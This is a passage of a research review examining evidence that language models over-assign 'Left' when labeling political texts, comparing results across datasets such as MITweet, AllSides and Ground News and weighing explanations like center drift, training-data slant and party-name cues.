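Llama-3's zero-shot macro-F1 was 7.3 on Personal Right and 14.0 on Military Force. If its overall score of 37.43 is an average over the twelve facets, it averaged 42.8 on the other ten. BERTweet, which Liu and colleagues trained on thousands of MITweet's labels, averaged 42.9 on the same ten. By this measure, nearly all of Llama-3's disadvantage relative to BERTweet came from the two facets with unusual definitions.

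Llama-3 compares less favorably on accuracy, where its average was 17.6 points below BERTweet's. Even if Llama-3 had mislabeled every tweet on both facets, those errors would explain only 12.9 points of the gap. At least 4.7 points must come from other tweets, so Llama-3 also made more mistakes than the trained BERTweet where "left" and "right" have fairly ordinary meanings.

A test by Chatterjee and Bauer gives some evidence that the labels themselves are inconsistent. They trained RoBERTa on some of the facets and tested it on the rest. A standard classifier like RoBERTa treats the labels as numbered categories, so it learns their meaning from the training tweets and not from the words "Left" and "Right". RoBERTa scored 8.9 on Personal Right and 19.5 on Military Force when those facets were left out of training, compared with 25.1 and 45.4 when they were included. Across all the left-out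 facets, it gave 62.3 percent of the Left and Right texts the opposite label, nearly twice the rate in the ordinary test.

The inconsistency would also explain a low score of 15.6 on Ethical Pursuit. Tweets about abortion are mostly labeled Left on that facet and mostly Right on Personal Right, so a model that learns one convention will tend to fail on the other. Part of the drop may instead come from label imbalance. Without Personal Right, 60 percent of MITweet's labels are Left, and a model trained on them may learn to default to Left in uncertain cases.

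### Whether definitions change the answers

If the model only misunderstands the labels, defining them in the prompt should fix the problem. When Xia and colleagues added definitions, accuracy rose by only about 4 points and macro-F1 fell by about as much. This is the best evidence against the vocabulary explanation, but it is not strong, because models do not reliably follow definitions.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) deliberately attached each definition in a researcher's codebook to the wrong label. The label "rally", for example, might come with the definition of a march. They then counted how often a model followed the new definition and how often it gave the text's original label. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labeled 1,000 texts from each of three political datasets under ten such rearrangements.

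| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label or no valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

A model like this might well keep labeling pacifism Left even when given a definition that makes it Right. The comparison is imperfect because the rearranged definitions were deliberately wrong, while MITweet's are unusual on only some facets. When Mishra and colleagues matched the definitions to the correct labels, adding them to the label names raised Mistral's score on the violence reports by about 10 points but changed the other two scores by only about a point. Definitions can help, but a small gain from adding them doesn't show that the model and the annotators already agreed on what the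 labels meant.

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes the resulting problem for political science in general. A model that doesn't follow the codebook may measure the broad background concept instead of the specific version the researcher defined. Here the broad concept is what people usually call left-wing, and the specific version is MITweet's scheme.

Examples may not be enough to change the meaning of a label either. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight small models examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews marked negative. The models included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, close relatives of the two that Xia and colleagues tested. After eight reversed examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the reversed label for 52.6 percent of one set of reviews and the true label for 47.4 percent, compared with 92.5 percent true labels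 after correctly labeled examples. The reversed examples made the model less accurate without reliably teaching it the new meaning. However, the prompt did not explain the reversal and still asked for the sentiment in the usual way.

Definitions and examples together seem to work better. Mishra and colleagues found that models followed rearranged definitions much more often when the labels on the examples had changed in the same way. Liu and colleagues had used this combination in their 2024 tests on MITweet, where some prompts added three hand-picked examples per facet to the definitions. These are the macro-F1 scores on the two facets, next to those of a trained model and a fixed rule:

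| Model or rule | Personal Right | Military Force |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, definitions and examples | 45.87 | 33.03 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, definitions and examples | 26.40 | 29.87 |
| BERTweet, trained on MITweet | 35.04 | 48.39 |
| Always the facet's commonest label | 31.3 | 25.4 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher on Personal Right than any trained model in the comparison. A model that favored Left regardless of the prompt could hardly have done so, since 88 percent of the labels on that facet are Right. At least one older model could therefore apply MITweet's meanings of left and right when the prompt explained them and gave examples. GPT-3.5 did much worse on Military Force, and Llama-2 did worse on Personal Right than a rule that always answers Right. Liu and colleagues published facet scores only for the prompts with examples, so it is unknown how much the definitions alone helped.

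### A test that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to remove the words "Left" and "Right" from the prompt. On Personal Right, the model would choose among "social responsibility", "individual right" and a middle position, and on Military Force, among "militarism", "pacifism" and a middle position. The researcher would then convert the answers to Left, Center and Right and score them as before. None of the published tests on MITweet does this.

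The 303 tweets that annotators marked Left on these two facets would also help. Of these, 171 favor social responsibility and 132 favor military strength. A model that uses the everyday meanings should call many of these tweets Right, while a model that favors the answer "Left" should call nearly all of them Left. This check needs only the zero-shot answers for each facet, without a new prompt.

| Explanation | Effect of using the names of the positions | Zero-shot answers on the 303 tweets |
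|---|---|---|
| The model uses the everyday meanings of left and right | Scores rise mainly on Personal Right and Military Force | Often Right |
| The model favors the word "Left" whatever the tweet | Scores rise on most facets | Nearly always Left |
| The model can't recognize the positions | Scores change little | No clear pattern |

More than one explanation may be true, so the results might fall between these rows. Comparing topics within Personal Right would then help separate the explanations. The COVID-19 tweets have 39 Right labels and 22 Left labels on this facet. Many presumably concern vaccines and public health rules, where defending individual rights leans right in everyday American usage. A model using the everyday meanings should match the annotators' labels on these tweets but not on abortion. A model with a fixed preference for Left would answer Left on both topics.

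### How far to trust the annotators

The annotators had little freedom to use their own sense of left and right. Liu and colleagues recruited graduate students in fields including public management, social science and communications, and explained the scheme to them with examples. They ran several rounds of trials, retraining the annotators after each one, until at least 70 percent of tweets passed the agreement check and the average alpha reached 75. The annotators worked on one topic at a time, after learning its background and seeing some representative tweets.

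High agreement after such training shows that people can apply the scheme consistently. They might not have called a defense of abortion rights "Right" without the training, which a zero-shot model has not received.

Agreement, measured by alpha, was lowest on Justice Orientation, Military Force and Personal Right, which together hold 51 percent of the labels. The published average of 83.1 counts every facet equally. Weighted by the number of labels, it is about 78. Part of the difference arises because alpha's correction for chance penalizes each disagreement more heavily when nearly all the labels are the same, as they are on Personal Right and Justice Orientation.

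The dataset excludes any tweet for which three annotators gave three different labels on a single facet. It also excludes any tweet for which only two annotators thought a facet relevant and those two disagreed on its label. A model's score on the remaining tweets therefore probably overstates how well it would do on an ordinary sample.

Center is the least clearly defined of the three labels. The original scheme defined only Left and Right for each facet, so the annotators had to decide for themselves what counted as Center. Liu and colleagues wrote definitions of Center only in 2024, after the annotation was complete, and the annotators never saw them. On Military Force, for example, the 2024 definition says that Center accepts the need for armed defense but gives priority to resolving conflicts without violence. Many tweets supporting Ukraine's defense would be Center by that definition.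 A model that follows the 2024 wording exactly can therefore still disagree with the annotators' labels.

### Other sources of ground truth

Datasets with more conventional definitions also have problems, partly because researchers use the word "ideology" to mean several things. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes between a position in a debate, a leaning on a left-right spectrum, and party membership. Each meaning suggests a different way of obtaining labels.

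The easiest way to label news is to rate each outlet once and give all of its articles the same label, which makes very large datasets possible. One collection that Liu and colleagues list has 2.3 million news articles without manual labels, while the largest hand-labeled one in the same list has 34,737. But a conservative newspaper also prints plain reports and columns by liberals, and this method labels them all Right. A model that correctly labels such a report Center is then marked wrong. If most of the outlets in a test lean right, these apparent errors can make the model seem to lean left.

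Ratings of individual articles avoid this problem. The 34,737 articles come from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news, and Chatterjee and Bauer stress that each label applies to the article, not its outlet. Even so, a model can learn to recognize the publisher's style instead of the leaning. In Chatterjee and Bauer's test on articles from publishers absent from the training data, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 34.4, little better than random guessing. An article-level label can also hide variation within the article, since a mostly neutral report may contain one slanted paragraph.

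For texts by politicians, the author's party can serve as the label. One of Baumann and colleagues' annotation tasks used tweets that politicians had posted before elections. Party membership is easy to verify and doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment, but it describes the author rather than the text. A Republican senator's holiday greeting would count as Right even if nothing in it was right-wing. A model would have to guess the party from the style or topic, and a refusal to guess would count as an error.

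A human rating also depends on who gives it. A conservative may see a moderately progressive tweet as Left, while a progressive sees the same tweet as Center. With three annotators and a majority vote, the final label can depend on which three people rated the tweet. Xia and colleagues present their method as a response to this problem, a way to match a model to a particular annotator's political viewpoint. But they trained and tested it on MITweet's majority labels, which combine several people's judgments, so their results can't show whether the method captures one person's viewpoint.

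Some researchers question whether a left-right label describes these texts at all. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, discuss two tweets written after the murder of George Floyd. One complains that people put all white people "into one box" and adds that more racism can't fix racism. The other supports Black Lives Matter and calls for collective change. The first is easy to label right and the second left, but Joseph and colleagues argue that these labels lose the important difference between the tweets' accounts of what racism is and whether it still shapes American society. MITweet uses facets to try to keep more of this detail, but each facet is still labeled left, center or right, and a model's output also depends on its own associations with those words.

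## Whether the lean appears in other models and datasets

If language models have a general preference for "Left", it should also appear when they label texts other than MITweet's tweets, under more familiar definitions of left and right. Researchers have tested this on news articles, news outlets and other collections of tweets, and they usually find systematic errors. Some of these errors lean left, but many lean toward the center and a few lean right. None comes close to the almost constant "Left" labeling that Xia and colleagues describe.

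### A small leftward shift in news ratings

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran the test with the most models. They gave 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 1,063 news articles and asked them to score each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The reference labels came from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines three organizations' ratings of each outlet, so every article from an outlet has the same label.

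On average, the models' scores were 0.26 points to the left of the labels, about a quarter of the distance between neighboring categories. By this measure, 24 of the 26 models leaned left. The 0.26-point average covers all the articles, including the partisan ones, though Sakhawat and colleagues describe it as a tendency to see neutral news as slightly left-leaning.

The average shift is only one part of a model's error. The other part is how much the errors vary from article to article, measured by their standard deviation. The two combine into a typical error:

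typical error = √(shift² + spread²)

The table gives these figures for nine of the models. The last row is a fixed rule, calculated from the mix of labels.

| Model or rule | Average shift | Spread of errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | −1.06 | 1.54 | 1.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.47 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −0.45 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Grok 4 | −0.38 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.33 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
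| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.21 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 nano | +0.09 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Answering 0 every time | −0.09 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

GPT-4.1 mini has almost no lean on average because its errors to the left and to the right cancel out, but its scores are further from the labels than GPT-5's. A researcher who compared the two models by average shift alone would therefore choose the less accurate one.

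None of these shifts looks like a collapse. A model that always answered −2, the score for "Left", would have a shift of about −2.1. Phi-3.5 mini's shift is close to that of a model that always answered −1, or "Lean Left", but its errors vary too much for it to have given the same answer every time. Llama 3 8B, the same size and generation as the Llama model in Xia and colleagues' experiment, had the second-largest lean, but its shift was less than half a step.

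Part of the shift could arise because the model rarely uses the ends of the scale. Scoring articles closer to zero moves right-wing articles to the left and left-wing articles to the right. The net shift is leftward here because the sample leans slightly right, with an average label of +0.09. Labeling articles by outlet has a similar effect, since it counts an outlet's plain reports as partisan. But a model that answered 0 every time would have a shift of only −0.09, so if each effect is equally strong for left-wing and right-wing articles, the two together explain at most a third of the 0.26.

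The models were also less accurate on articles from right-wing outlets.

| Outlet's label | Articles (approx.) | Model chose the right category | Average distance from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Left | 3 | 19.2% | 1.31 |
| Left | 55 | 42.4% | 1.01 |
| Lean Left | 311 | 31.4% | 0.88 |
| Center | 353 | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Lean Right | 175 | 19.9% | 1.11 |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% | 1.61 |
| Far Right | 28 | 2.1% | 1.88 |

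Sakhawat and colleagues emphasize the gap between the far left and the far right, but their 78 far-left ratings come from 26 models scoring the same three articles. The gap between Left and Right is in the same direction and is based on many more articles. On Lean Right articles, the average distance from the label was greater than 1, which is worse than if the models had scored every article 0. The models probably placed a fair number of these articles on the left.

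Across all the articles, the average distance was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the rule that always assigns 0. The outlet labels make the models look worse than they are. The agreement among 24 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same articles and labels. If Ground News places some outlets too far right, every model will appear to lean left.

Sakhawat and colleagues also gave the models three political questionnaires and found no statistically significant link between the answers and the labelling errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored furthest left on the Political Compass's economic scale but had a smaller than average shift in the news test, while Grok 4 scored closest to the economic center and had a larger than average shift. However, the study could have missed a weak link, because it tested only 26 models and nearly all of them fell in the same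 quarter of the compass.

### Outlets and stances in older tests

An earlier test of GPT-4 found an even smaller shift. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs left, right, and center*, gave the model only the web addresses of 5,877 news outlets and asked it to place each one on a seven-step left-right scale. The test therefore measured what GPT-4 had learned about the outlets rather than how it classifies text. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, one of the three organizations behind the Ground News labels, and were on average 0.08 steps further left.

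GPT-4 gave no rating for about two thirds of the outlets. These tended to be outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers centrist, so the result provides little evidence about the outlets whose labels a small lean is most likely to change.

The size of an error can also depend on whose ratings are used as the reference. GPT-4 placed *The Economist* at center-right. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the magazine as center, which puts GPT-4 one step too far right. AllSides and Ad Fontes Media rate it as leaning slightly left, which makes GPT-4's error larger.

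Stance detection tests for the lean less directly, because the model answers "for", "against" or "neutral", not "Left". In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) ran GPT-3.5 and several open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, on two collections of tweets and one of news articles. They classified each stance as left-leaning or right-leaning by American standards, counting support for Donald Trump as right-leaning, for example, and calculated F1 separately for the two groups.

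On the 323 news articles, the models did better with left-leaning stances in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt and tied in the other, with an average gap of about 9 points. On the two collections of tweets, the models generally did better with left-leaning stances in one and right-leaning stances in the other, but the paper's text and its table of scores contradict each other about which collection had which result. Both collections date from 2016 and include tweets about Clinton, so even similar material can produce opposite results.

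In one of the two collections, the difference may come from a preference for the word "against" rather than from politics. All of that collection's right-leaning stances are "against" something, such as abortion or the feminist movement, and all of its left-leaning stances are "for" something, so a model with this preference would appear to recognize right-wing tweets better. The other collection avoids this problem because being for Trump and being against Clinton both count as right-leaning.

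Ng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models or between the four prompts they tried. Results differed mainly between datasets. One prompt asked the model to describe a text's political bias before deciding on its stance, but this didn't remove the gap.

### Errors that change with the topic

Direction can vary even within one collection of news. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* compares how Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models labeled news articles on five topics as left, center or right. For each topic it reports an asymmetry score:

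asymmetry = (rightward errors − leftward errors) / (rightward errors + leftward errors)

A score of +1 means all the counted errors were rightward, and −1 means all were leftward. Asterisks mark scores that differ significantly from zero.

| Topic | Articles | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4,232 | +0.23* | +0.20* | +0.15* | +0.48* |
| Race and racism | 421 | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
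| Immigration | 1,136 | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.12* | +0.23* |
| LGBT issues | 282 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | +0.27* |
| Abortion | 251 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.20 |

All four models made mostly rightward errors on elections, and all but GPT made mostly leftward errors on race. No score is significant on abortion, but a moderate lean could easily go undetected with only 251 articles. GPT's abortion score is close to scores that are significant for other models on topics with more articles.

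These scores count left or center articles labeled Right as rightward errors, and right articles labeled Left or Center as leftward errors. This definition is odd because it leaves out left articles labeled Center and center articles labeled Left.

Leaving out left articles labeled Center makes a drift toward the center look like a drift to the left. Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 left articles and 30 of 100 right articles Center, and makes no other mistakes. It treats the two sides equally, but it scores −1 because only the 30 right articles count as errors, and all of those errors are leftward.

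This probably explains why Gemini's results seem inconsistent. On four of the five topics, Gemini either has the most negative score or shares the leftward pattern, yet it also mislabeled left-wing news more often than any other model and right-wing news less often. It answered Center more often than any other model, especially on race and LGBT issues, so many of its errors on left-wing articles would be missing from the score.

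The positive scores for elections are more informative. A reluctance to leave the center would lower the score, so the models must have labeled a substantial number of left and center articles Right. A model that answered Left to nearly everything would rarely make that mistake and would score close to −1 on every topic. Even on race, about a fifth to a quarter of the counted errors by Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini were left or center articles labeled Right. So none of the four models can have collapsed to the left on any of these topics.

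Leftward errors can be common even on a topic where the overall score is near zero. Immigration was one of the topics on which the models most often labeled right-wing articles Left, although Qwen's and DeepSeek's overall scores on that topic are almost balanced.

### Errors toward the middle

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 12,000 news articles from AllSides, using a prompt that included a few labeled examples. The articles were split equally among left, center and right, so guessing at random or always giving the same answer would be right a third of the time.

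| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% |

The ninth model, Gemini 3 Pro, did nearly as well as GPT-5. Most of the models used Center too often, a pattern that Kennedy and colleagues call center-collapse. It was strongest in the commercial models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 used Left and Right more often than the others.

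Llama 3.1 was the exception, placing articles further right than their labels. Kennedy and colleagues call this a left-wing bias, perhaps because a left-wing reader tends to see other people's writing as right-wing. The term can therefore mean that a model labels too many texts Right, as here, or too many Left, as in left prediction collapse.

Most of the commercial models largely agreed with one another but disagreed with AllSides. The low accuracy may come from a bias they share, or from many articles containing little evidence of the leaning that AllSides gave them.

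Models do use the labels Left and Right when a text is openly partisan. Kennedy and colleagues also had each model write slanted summaries of news articles, which Gemini 3 Pro then labeled. Gemini gave the intended label to 95 percent of Grok 4's left-wing summaries and 83 percent of its right-wing ones. The figures for GPT-5's summaries were 89 and 61 percent. Models may write weaker right-wing summaries, or Gemini may be less likely to recognize them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

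*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can shift a model's politics, includes a similar check. Six models from six companies classified the study's short answer options as left-wing or right-wing without seeing the intended labels, and agreed with those labels 92 percent of the time. The left-wing and right-wing options were about equally extreme, so neither side was much easier to spot. Evidently, these models have less trouble knowing what left and right mean than classifying ordinary news, in which the leaning is faint or mixed.

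Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models available in late 2025. No comparable test of frontier models released since then has been found. Better general ability doesn't guarantee a smaller lean. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* found that larger models preferred left-wing politicians more strongly than smaller models did.

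The three small models in Kotte's audit also drifted toward the middle on tweets about abortion, under all four prompts. The first prompt only gave the task. The second described the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety and fairness, the third described it as a "deterministic text-classification function", and the fourth allowed brief reasoning before the answer. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each model labeled "against". The true figure was 67.5 percent.

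| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Classification function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Brief reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

No prompt brought any model within 13 points of the true figure. Brief reasoning helped Mistral by 10 points but made Qwen slightly worse, while the safety prompt helped Qwen but hurt Mistral. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore not help another.

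This drift can easily be mistaken for a political lean. A researcher who recorded "against" as Right would find far too few Right labels, and the models would seem to lean left.

Some models also overuse the neutral label in a task without a left-right scale. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model labels for about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts on the war between Israel and Hamas. The labels recorded whether a text was biased against Israel, Palestine, both or neither, and three more categories covered unclear and other cases. Without guidelines, two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, labeled too many texts "Unbiased". A third, FLAN-T5, often labeled texts as biased when the annotators had found no bias.

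GPT-5 agreed more closely with the annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5 improved substantially when the prompt defined the labels, a better result than Xia and colleagues got from definitions on MITweet.

### Errors that cancel in the total

In Kotte's hate-speech test, Zephyr's errors canceled out only because of the mix of tweets. Zephyr missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 percent of the harmless ones. With 43 percent of the tweets hateful, the two errors are equal:

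0.43 × 0.316 ≈ 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.136

If only 10 percent of the tweets were hateful and Zephyr kept the same error rates, it would report 28 percent:

0.10 × 0.684 + 0.90 × 0.239 ≈ 0.28

Changing the prompt alone also disturbed the balance, with estimates ranging from 36.6 to 47.0 percent. A model's share of Left labels can likewise be correct on one sample but not on another.

Another kind of error cancels out in the total because it pushes some texts left and others right. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined how strongly an article's tone toward a political figure or topic affects its label. Llama 3.3 70B scored how positive each of 9,830 AllSides articles was about its topics. The study kept these scores fixed and varied only the source of the ideology labels, which was either AllSides's experts or one of three models.

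Articles that treated Donald Trump more positively tended to be labeled further right, whoever labeled them. Chatterjee scored Left as 0, Center as 1 and Right as 2, then estimated how far the average label would move if coverage of Trump changed from fairly negative (the 25th percentile of tone) to fairly positive (the 75th). The estimate used 1,424 articles about both Trump and politics in general.

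| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 against the experts | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides experts | – | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.1 | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.6 | 0.316 |

Without fine-tuning, the effect was about twice as large in both models' labels as in the experts' labels. Praise for Democratic politicians also moved the models' labels too far left. These errors would distort a study of how partisan a politician's coverage is, even if the overall shares of Left and Right were correct.

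Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on human labels brought the effect close to the experts' and raised macro-F1 by 22 points. But a higher macro-F1 didn't always come with a more realistic effect. Llama scored higher than GPT-4o-mini did before fine-tuning, yet exaggerated the effect more. Llama's result may be partly an artifact, because Llama also supplied the tone scores. If it misread an article, the error could affect both its label and its tone score. That explanation doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini.

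The estimate from the experts' labels is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.27, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain. However, Chatterjee found the same order in a separate analysis of all the articles, where the effect of tone toward Trump was 0.043 with the experts' labels, 0.045 with the fine-tuned model's and 0.106 with Llama's.

### One lean or several

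These tests don't support the idea that language models in general collapse to the left. The best evidence for a shared lean is the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, in which nearly all the models rated news slightly further left than the outlets' labels. Hernandes and Corsi found a shift in the same direction. Both shifts are small compared with the models' other errors and depend on where rating organizations place the center.

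Drift toward the center appears in at least as many studies as a left lean does, and it can look like a lean in either direction depending on the mix of texts. Suppose a model labels 40 percent of left texts and 40 percent of right texts Center, and labels all other texts correctly. In a collection of 10 left, 20 center and 70 right texts, it labels 28 right texts and 4 left texts Center, so it seems to lean left. In a collection with the opposite mix, it seems to lean right by the same amount.

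Center drift accounts for only part of the shift in the 26-model audit, and it would not make a model label Center tweets Left, as Qwen reportedly did on MITweet. So some models probably do lean left on some material.

Results for the Llama family on one dataset are a poor guide to results on another. On MITweet, Llama 3 8B made large errors on the two facets where most labels are Right. Llama 3 8B rated Ground News articles too far left, while its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, rated AllSides articles too far right. The two news tests differed in the articles, the source of the labels, the answer scale and the use of examples, and any of these could have changed the direction of the error. Lowering the score for Left might improve the Ground News ratings, but it would push the AllSides ratings, which are already too far right, further from the correct labels.

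## Where the lean may arise

A model can return "Left" too often for several reasons, and each calls for a different correction. The model may have picked up a political slant from its training data or from later tuning. A party name or a turn of phrase in the text may push the model toward "Left". Xia and colleagues favor a third explanation, that the model may represent the text well but still give the word "Left" too high a score in the last step. Most of the evidence about training concerns the opinions models state, and only a few experiments have tested what changes the labels they assign.

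### Political text in the training data

The training data that researchers can inspect contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled six datasets used to train three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

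| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Requests with model answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
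| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The classifier was a pair of language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, so a lean in their labels could distort the counts. On news articles with human labels, the pair correctly identified only 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. It often labeled left-leaning articles neutral, which would make the imbalance look too small. But more than nine in ten documents are neutral, so wrongly labeling even a small share of them Left could make the imbalance look too large. A separate count, based only on the known leanings of news outlets, also showed more left-leaning articles in the three pretraining datasets it covered.

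Ceron and colleagues then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between a model's answers and the positions in its training data was 0.88. This is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because each correlation is based on only eight points. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's data about as well as its own.

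It is also unclear how left-leaning text would lead to "Left" labels. An article in favor of a higher minimum wage is rarely described as left-wing in its own text, so a dataset can contain many such articles without making a model more likely to answer "Left".

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to connect training data to classification errors. It tested how partisan pretraining affected the detection of hate speech and misinformation. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as unfair predictions, especially in tasks involving social or identity groups. Political training data can therefore change how a model classifies texts. But hate speech and misinformation detection have no "Left" label, so the result can't explain why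 a model would overuse one.

### Instruction tuning

Faulborn and colleagues found that tuned models scored further left than base models in all three families for which they had base versions (Falcon, Llama and Mistral). The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and depends on how often a model agrees and disagrees with statements from each side. Base models scored near zero, but a model that answered at random would too, and the base models' answers were unstable. The base version of Llama 2 7B, for example, scored well to the right when prompted to respond to a statement and moderately to the left when prompted for its opinion.

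Other comparisons suggest that tuning mostly strengthens an existing lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as its tuned versions on the eight policy issues, but more weakly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo on seven survey questions. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but in several cases it reversed the lean.

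Experiments that change the tuning data give firmer evidence of a cause. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model's opinions to the right on most of the other topics tested, including criminal justice, and left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them to the left. The right-leaning version even preferred right as a literal direction. A model's politics may thus be connected to its preference for the words "left" and "right", which would allow its opinions to affect the labels it assigns. But these results concern the model's own answers, not its labels for other people's texts.

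No published study seems to have compared how base and tuned versions of the same model assign left, center and right labels. In the closest study, *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they supported or opposed posts by politicians from 23 countries, and examined how instruction tuning affects the consistency of the answers. Each model first had to identify the position a post expressed, which is close to labelling, but the study measures the model's own stance toward that position.

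### The argument that alignment makes a left lean inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training models to be harmless and honest inevitably makes them lean left. According to Hagendorff, harmlessness in practice means avoiding discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of the left, while developers' guidelines omit values that conservatives emphasize, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty has a similar effect because it commits a model to the scientific consensus, and denial of climate change or vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

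The weak point in Hagendorff's argument is the claim that alignment inevitably produces a left lean. Left and right disagree about what counts as harm, so a commitment to avoiding harm doesn't by itself favor the left. Opponents of abortion, for example, regard it as a grave harm to the unborn child. Developers could also rewrite current guidelines, which omit conservative values. Hagendorff cites the study by Faulborn and colleagues in support, but in that study GPT-4, an aligned model, scored close to the center.

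The argument would not apply to labels even if it were right about opinions. The honest label for a conservative tweet is "Right", so training for honesty gives a model no reason to answer "Left". Training for harmlessness might make a model less likely to attach a political label to someone's words, but this would lead to refusals or neutral answers.

### Party names in the text

Some errors may come from the text itself, if a name or writing style affects the label more than the content does. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested the effect of party names by repeating an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on ten human coders. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and created versions of each with one of four party names or no party name.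 Two GPT models and two Llama models then labeled every version as positive, neutral or negative toward immigration.

The table shows how each party name shifted the labels, compared with the same statements without a name. The figures are coefficients from a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements and between coders. Positive values mean more positive labels.

| Party named | Human coders | Language models |
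|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Social Democrats (center-left) | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| People's Party (center-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

Only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party affected the human coders' labels, while all four names affected the models' labels, and more strongly. Part of this difference may come from how the models' labels were produced. Each was the majority result of ten runs, which reduces random variation, and coefficients of this kind grow when labels vary less at random.

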